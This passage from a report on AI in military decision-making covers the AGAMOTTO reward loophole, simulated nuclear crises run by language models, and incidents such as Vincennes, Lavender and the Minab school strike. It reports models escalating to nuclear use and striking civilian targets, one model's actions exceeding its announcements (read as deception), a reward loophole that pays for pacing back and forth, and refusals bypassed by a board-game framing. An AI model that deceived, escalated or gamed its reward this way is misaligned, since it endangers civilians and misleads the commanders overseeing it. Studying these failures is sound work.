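Viability is a pass-or-fail test of a single plan, but a commander deciding between viable plans has to compare them. In the original example, both river crossings are viable, but the southern one has an expected utility of 58 and the northern one 48. A tool that always recommended the northern crossing would score 100 percent for viability, even though its choice has an expected utility 10 points lower.

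Viability matters more when nobody checks the plans. Suppose an unworkable plan is worth nothing, and 48 percent of the staff's plans are viable, compared with 97 percent of the software's. An army that carried out every plan unchecked should then prefer the software unless the staff's workable plans were, on average, more than twice as good as the software's. But armies do check plans, and if reviewers reject or repair the unworkable ones, the choice depends much more on how good the workable ones are, which the published DASH results don't measure.

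To measure it, someone has to put values on outcomes. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) publishes the values used in a US Army prototype that plans attacks by small units. The software learns by trial and error in a simulation of a training village in California, where a squad of about ten soldiers attacks a similar enemy squad. It earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and it loses 5 points if its own squad is destroyed and 0.5 for each of its soldiers killed. Unlike the scores in the DASH trials, these values allow an officer to object that a soldier's life is worth more than 1.1 enemy deaths.

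Even an open list of values can contain a mistake that is hard to notice. AGAMOTTO's software also earns 0.002 points for each decision that takes it closer to the enemy and loses only 0.0008 for each one that takes it farther away. A squad that walked back and forth would gain 0.0012 points per round trip. If each of the 5,000 steps in a training run counts as a decision, the squad could collect 3 points without fighting.

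By comparison, an attack that wins at the cost of five soldiers earns 5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 7 points, and one that kills five enemies but loses the whole squad earns −5 − 5 + 2.25 = −7.75. If we ignore the small rewards for movement during the attack, the squad does better by pacing unless its chance of winning is above about 73 percent. The software may never find this loophole, and discounting later rewards makes it smaller. A higher penalty for moving away, 0.002, would close it. A viability score would not reveal it, because a plan to advance and withdraw is feasible.

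Corbett tests the tool on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and requires results within six hours, roughly the time a small unit has for planning. The current simulation leaves out reconnaissance, drones and artillery. A planned study with human leaders will measure how much time and mental effort the tool saves them. Such savings would not show whether the leaders also make better decisions with it.

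An experimenter could answer that question by asking commanders for their utilities before they see any plans, letting them choose with and without the software, and playing out the chosen plans against a live opponent. This takes many runs, because a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed. At the river, an experimenter who didn't know the probabilities would need about 56 runs of each crossing to clearly distinguish a 10-point difference in the averages from luck. The number could be higher with a live opponent, who would start to learn which crossing the commander prefers.

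## Simulated crises in which AI models decide

In the Air Force trials, people decided what to do with the software's plans. In other studies, large language models run whole countries in simulated crises as autonomous agents, with humans out of the loop. Most of these studies measure escalation, meaning moves that make a conflict more intense or dangerous.

### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one language model ran all eight fictional nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The prompts described the consequences as real and didn't mention a simulation. The five models tested included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4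 without the usual training to be helpful and harmless. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nations tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

Simulations that test only AI models don't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. Aggressiveness varied between models and depended on whether a model wrote out a discussion among the players or only named the team's actions. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. Later papers sometimes cite this study as showing that models are much more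 aggressive than experts, which overstates its findings.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see how much the settings matter. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average per nation was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the average to 3.33. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

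Their experiment shows that a user can make a model less aggressive, but not that this improves its decisions. As they acknowledge, the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieves its goals, so a nation that disarmed and lost everything would get an excellent score.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models into a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the models led two fictional powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with more troops. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement.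 Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions form a ladder, an idea Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The top ten involve nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use is under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, which range from −95 to 1,000.

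In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the rung called "Limited Nuclear Use" or went higher. The percentages below are shares of the 14 sides each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
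| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of all choices. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks that Payne could follow up.

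King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to threats, while Payne applies it to nuclear use. Payne's count includes every rung above limited use, and two of those rungs are threats, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack could be somewhat lower. The figure is also a rate per game, and each game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 percent chance of being high enough to count, 96 percent of games would include at least one such choice.

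To represent accidents, the program also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a model's nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. A LessWrong essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and that they happened 46 times. They caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both times by replacing GPT-5.2's choice. Payne reports this openly, but he also writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach the top rung, although GPT never chose it and only Gemini did so deliberately.

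### What a deadline changes

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline and on all eight sides it played with one. Payne calls the model a "Jekyll and Hyde" and warns that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another.

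The warning is sound, but the change doesn't prove that the model's utilities were unstable, because the best choice can depend on how many turns are left even when utilities stay fixed. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 20 and mutual destruction 0, and a nuclear strike leads to victory or destruction with equal probability. Striking then has an expected utility of 50. A side that is behind but has many turns left may have a 60 percent chance of recovering without a strike, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. On the last turn, waiting means certain defeat, which is worth 20, so striking has the higher expected utility.

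On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An opponent who worked backwards from the deadline would have expected this late escalation, but Claude didn't. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before losing to a nuclear attack.

GPT-5.2's patience in the open-ended games is harder to explain, because it lost all four against other models. It may have overestimated its chances of recovering, or put a higher priority on avoiding nuclear war than on winning, and its choices alone don't distinguish between these explanations. Payne favors the second and suggests that training on human ratings gave the model a preference for restraint that weakens only under great pressure, though he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's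 training data.

The deadline games also had more alarming prompts. In one, leaders were told that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they faced the overthrow of their government and were told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even when told that survival required striking first. That suggests the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would show whether it did.

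### What the models wrote

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and much of it reads like competent strategy. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game, it chose several nuclear strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an all-out attack.

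Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 percent of the time on the lower rungs, where little was at stake. On the middle rungs, its actions exceeded its announcements 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception that exploited earlier trust, though the intention is harder to establish than the pattern itself.

Some of the models' reasoning repeats the prompt. The briefing for one of the two leaders described his decision style as "intuitive with bravado" and his character as unpredictable. Gemini's output described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool used on purpose, which Payne treats as a sign of self-awareness. Claude's justification for an escalation cited "the instruction" that the opportunity might not come again. These passages follow the roles set in the prompt, so they are weak evidence of a personality that would appear in other settings.

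Payne had each model write an assessment before choosing and passed that text to the next step, so the reasoning could influence the choice, though it didn't always obviously do so. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Payne also found that in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately without acting on it.

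### Asking the same question five times

If a model has stable utilities and one option is clearly best, it should choose that option every time it gets the same question. Payne's games can't test this because no two follow the same course. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly by giving eight models each of 9,514 prompts five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios behind the prompts, which were then varied by changing the countries and adding sentences.

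Half of the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis. The model recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The other half cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, and Claude never did. A model's answers in one area poorly predicted its answers in another. For example, Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model but refused to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time.

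All five of a model's answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row 44 percent of the time. An average near 43 percent is therefore compatible with models usually giving the same answer to a prompt, although answers to some prompts were probably split almost evenly.

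Random choice is sometimes justified. A mixed strategy requires it, and someone who is indifferent between two options can pick either. But these models weren't concealing their choices from an enemy, and an indifferent adviser should tell the commander that two options are equally good. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows varied answers. A lower setting would make the answers agree more often, but mainly by suppressing the less likely ones. A consistent model also isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, yet it recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

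The country being advised affected how often models recommended nuclear options more than the added sentences did. Models recommended them in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but did not raise it significantly for the other five models. These differences do not necessarily mean the models were inconsistent, because countries have different military doctrines and a threat to survival is a relevant fact.

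### The same crisis in Japanese

Translating a prompt adds no relevant fact. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis in four languages. The model advises a country that has nuclear weapons against one that has none. Launching wins immediately and carries no risk of retaliation, and the prompt says the country's leaders expect to win. It doesn't mention civilians or ethics. These are the shares of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch, with 30 runs for each figure:

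| | Losing unless it launches | Evenly matched | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |

Each row makes sense on its own, since launches become rarer as they become less necessary. Suppose winning is worth 100, not winning is worth 0, and the moral harm of launching subtracts *m*. Launching is better when 100 − *m* is more than 100 times the chance of winning without it. If that chance is one half in the even case, the English answers in that case imply that *m* is below 50, while the Japanese answers imply that it is between 50 and 100. No single value of *m* fits both rows, so the model's implied utilities changed with the language.

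Touchent found that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the third case, with an English prompt, telling Claude to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, while the rate was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. A faulty translation can't explain this difference because the prompt was in English both times.

Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended launching in most runs, regardless of language. They were more consistent than Claude, but this was hardly an improvement, since launching meant destroying a defenseless country when their side was already winning.

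### Choosing what to bomb

Escalation scores treat all air strikes of a given intensity alike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the targets of the strikes. It adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to an air conflict among six nations, again with one model running all of them for 14 turns. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions. The 30 possible actions included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge and a power station.

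| | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall concedes that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them are strikes, but that can't be the whole explanation. Random choices would produce 42 civilian strikes per simulation if all six nations took three actions, the maximum allowed, on every turn. The models chose far fewer, so they were avoiding civilian targets, though not reliably.

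The strikes on civilian targets also came in clusters. LLaMA's simulations were about four times as likely as Gemini's to include any, but both models averaged just over five in the simulations that had them. One nation's strike may have provoked the others, or the models may have imitated strikes they read about in the log of earlier turns.

Drinkall used recent wars to estimate the civilian deaths from a strike on each type of target, for example 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average estimate for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, based on three historical cases per type of target, and Drinkall used them only for comparison. The increase suggests that a test of a single decision could miss some of the harm an agent would do in a long conflict.

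### The model, the prompt or the payoffs

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to keep the model fixed and change the game:

| Setting | What a nuclear strike could achieve | How GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | No score or stated result | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | More territory, with a risk of retaliation | Reached nuclear use on 1 of 6 sides |
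| Payne, with a deadline | The same, and perhaps a last chance to avoid defeat | Reached nuclear use on 8 of 8 sides |
| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

A rate per answer differs from a rate per game, but that difference can't explain a range from almost never to almost always. The payoffs and the prompt clearly matter a lot, and the model matters too. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond the first nuclear rung, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities.

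Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and two games ended exactly at the deadline with a nuclear strike that counted as a knockout. Payne finds it puzzling that no model ever made a concession. He suggests that training may rule out surrender or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under this scoring, a concession could only lose ground compared with standing still. The scoring also left out nearly all the harms of nuclear war.

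Payne answers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models by arguing that they needed some familiar context, that each model played both sides, and that they behaved very differently despite the same briefings. These arguments are a good defense of his claims about differences between models, but weak support for claims about what the models had in common, such as frequent nuclear use, which the shared game could have caused.

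Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people produces data only about language models. They aren't surprised that models escalate, since the models learned from books about threats and resolve and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Payne largely agrees that his subject is "machine psychology", but he hopes simulations can also teach strategists about human crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

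Few studies include human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues left them out because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need many experts. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, compares simulations of a war over Taiwan with exercises played by people. In both, nuclear use became most likely when a side was about to lose the conventional war, and in the simulations it usually remained limited. Keay gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how closely the two agreed.

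Nothing real is at stake for a model in any of these games, and some prompts made this obvious. Touchent presented the crisis as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, and those models escalated too. None of these studies varied only whether the prompt presented the crisis as a game or as real, which would be an easy experiment.

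Fixed lists of options may also force choices that a model wouldn't otherwise make. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others, often to propose cooperation with conditions attached. At least one of two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 proposed alternatives to the model's usual answer. The lists therefore distort answers about arms control more than answers about escalation.

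Several early findings also hold for newer models, which still escalate in many games, differ widely from one another, and change their behavior strongly with wording and settings. The early finding that nuclear use is rare holds in the benchmark but not in games that reward such use. The exact percentages are already out of date because the newest models in these studies date from early 2026 and developers have since released much stronger ones.

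### When the model only advises

The results on repeated questions and translation apply most directly to decision support, because those models only recommended an action. Payne's and Drinkall's results depend on long sequences of moves that nobody reviewed. A commander who had to approve each move could have stopped Drinkall's simulated wars at the first proposal to bomb a hospital. Drinkall considers his results relevant to decision support anyway, because a hurried officer might approve such a proposal. Rivera and colleagues also warn that people who rely heavily on an AI adviser can end up letting it make the decisions.

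An officer who asks a model once sees only one of the answers it might have given. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs, there is a 33 percent chance that none of five runs will recommend one. A staff could have the software ask the question many times, in different words and perhaps different languages, and show the commander how often each course of action came up. If the recommendation changes with the wording, the staff should work out the probabilities and utilities itself.

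The differences between countries also matter when a model only gives advice. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of those for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The model was inferring the government's values from training text about that government. A commander whose government had quietly changed its position would get advice based on the old one, and might not notice unless the assumption appeared in the answer.

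## Records from systems used in war

Unlike studies of simulated crises, records from war cover people who used decision support systems or automated weapons when lives were at stake. But the records come from inquiries, leaks and interviews, and armies keep many of the details secret.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

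The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly since takeoff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes. The tapes show a plane climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting the code the control tower had assigned it. Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and that identification was a matter for human judgement.

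The crew misidentified the plane within minutes. An operator briefly picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment did not follow a moving target unless somebody adjusted it. One officer suggested that the plane might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification. The plane did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

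Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire. He had planned to engage it at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions typical of a fighter. When the plane was between 15 and 12 miles away, an operator began reporting that it was losing altitude. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later, while the plane was still climbing. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude. His air-warfare adviser passed on the operator's report without looking at the small readout directly in front of him, which showed the plane's altitude.

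The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably didn't settle the issue, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the other warning signs remained. In decision theory terms, they disagreed about the value of information. Checking the readout, which took a second or two, could have saved everyone on board if Crist was right, but was worth little if Crowe was right, since the captain would have fired anyway.

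The inquiry attributed the false reports mainly to stress and the operator's expectation of an attack. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds a software cause. Aegis had matched its track of the airliner with one from another American ship, the *Sides*, and adopted that ship's number for it. It then reassigned the old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The system's measurements were right, but its numbering helped the crew mistake the jet's data for the airliner's.

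The official inquiry found that Aegis made no identification that the crew could have rejected. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. Too much trust in the system may have done more harm than too little. The captain of the *Sides* concluded from the plane's steady climb and lack of fighter emissions that it was an airliner, but he did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information.

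After an attack on another American warship in 1987, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The crew had labeled the plane "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe believed that Rogers would have had to treat the plane the same way under either label.

This case is unusually well documented. The tapes recorded which buttons the operators pressed, so investigators could compare what people remembered with what their consoles displayed. But the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder, the published version of their report has deletions, and the officers judging the crew belonged to the same armed forces. Crowe recommended adding an indicator to the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The altitude histories in the Navy's later decision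 support system would have shown the same thing.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an air defense system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack.

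Of the systems in these cases, Patriot came closest to being an autonomous agent. According to War on the Rocks, automated air defenses complete engagements without human intervention, but only within narrow conditions that a person has set in advance. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Sensors confirmed eight successes, the ninth was a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board's public summary doesn't specify what the operators did in each engagement, so some may have involved more human control than others.

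Patriot batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The aircraft were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. One had been misclassified as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two of eleven targets.

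However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and batteries mistakenly fired on only about one in 20,500. In the kind of war the protocol was designed for, with perhaps 100 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same error rate per sortie would make only about one engagement in 2,000 a mistake. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, and nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. The protocol was unsuitable because of this ratio of friends to enemies, which someone could have estimated before the invasion.

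The board recommended giving operators more control. Of the eleven engagements, nine were right and two were wrong. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, then under the approval rule, having an operator review these engagements does more good than harm only if the operator is more than 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong engagement as a right one. Delay makes this harder, since a missile that arrives while the operator is thinking counts as a right engagement stopped. The coalition also feared chemical warheads. If letting a missile through were ten times as bad as losing an aircraft, the ratio would have to exceed 45.

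Operators in 2003 would have struggled to meet even the lower figure. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied. An operator asked to approve each shot would have lacked the same information as the machine. The board therefore also wanted better identification and links, and safe return corridors for aircraft.

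The totals are well documented, but the causes are less so. The board's full report is classified, and according to its summary, there is often too little data to establish exactly what failed in each incident.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two targeting tools in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Lavender estimates how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phone numbers often could raise someone's score.

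The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call first described Lavender in April 2024, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. According to a summary of their account in Fortune (2024), Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants, and the army knew that it was right in only about 90 percent of cases. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), an officer would spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the target was male. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp".

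Israel rejects this account. In an explanation last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) states that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. It also states that neither tool may be the only basis for identifying a target. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

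The Post's reporting falls between the two. The Post found that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. Poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only check required was that the target was a man. The IDF and the Post's sources could both be right about the review, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the sources describe what some soldiers did. Their accounts of whether Lavender scores people are harder to reconcile.

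Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Post's investigation that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The second conclusion has better support. A three-minute minimum contradicts 20 seconds as a general rule, but a check that only establishes the target's sex could easily be done in 20 seconds.

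The limit that people set on civilian deaths per strike can matter far more than the software's error rate. A former legal adviser to the IDF told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli organization Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, said that in the Gaza war it was about 15 for a single low-level Hamas member. Suppose each strike killed the target and 15 bystanders, and one target in ten was misidentified. Cutting misidentifications to one in a hundred would avoid 9 percent of the strikes and save about 1.4 lives per strike on average. Lowering the limit from 15 to one would save 14 per strike. This is only an illustration, since actual deaths per strike were surely often below the limit.

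Software also helped estimate the number of bystanders, and one method was crude. A soldier told the Post that his unit estimated how full buildings were by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display turned green, and a commander could then consider the strike. Suppose 400 of a district's 1,000 residents are still at home, but half of them are children without phones or people with dead batteries. The software would count 200 phones and show green at 20 percent, although 40 percent of residents are still there.

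Individual analysts could look up the basis for a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between algorithms and human sources, so a commander might not have known which judgements came from software. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

This record is much weaker than the one from the *Vincennes*. Most of the sources are anonymous, partly because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. The IDF has an interest in defending its conduct, and some of the former officers had opposed the shift towards AI. Neither side has published logs of how long reviewers spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

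### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The American side relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and includes Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders.

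The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people.

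War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be the time available if one person made all the decisions, one after another, on that day. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each decision, and staffs had prepared many of the targets beforehand. The figure describes the pace of the campaign, and nobody has published how long people spent reviewing each target.

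Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. By the definitions used here, that makes Maven a decision support system with a human in the loop. But his statement leaves open how much the person who approved a strike knew about the target, and whether they had time to find out more.

More targets did not bring victory either. By July, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes lead to success. In decision theory, the number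 of targets is a poor measure of utility, because after thousands of strikes, another may add very little.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Other counts differ slightly.

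The error began years before anyone used Maven to plan the attack. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the main targeting database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, The Decoder reports.

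In 2026 the site was therefore still listed as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some personnel relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

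Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews were optional but had become routine in recent years. Hegseth had cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. It is unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

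There is evidence that AI-enabled software was part of the process and, according to the officials, that people relied on it too much. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the evidence does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The evidence also does not show that Maven was necessary for the strike to happen. Human planners working from the same database might have made the same mistake, though a slower campaign would have given them more time to notice it.

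The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so the public has to rely mostly on unnamed officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That finding concerns the conduct of the United States and doesn't establish what the software contributed.

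Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts also suggest automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps. If such a check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and an analyst needed half an hour to review each flagged target, ten analysts could finish in two and a half hours. That delay is small for a planned attack but could be too long for a target that is about to move.

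### Machines, people and rules set beforehand

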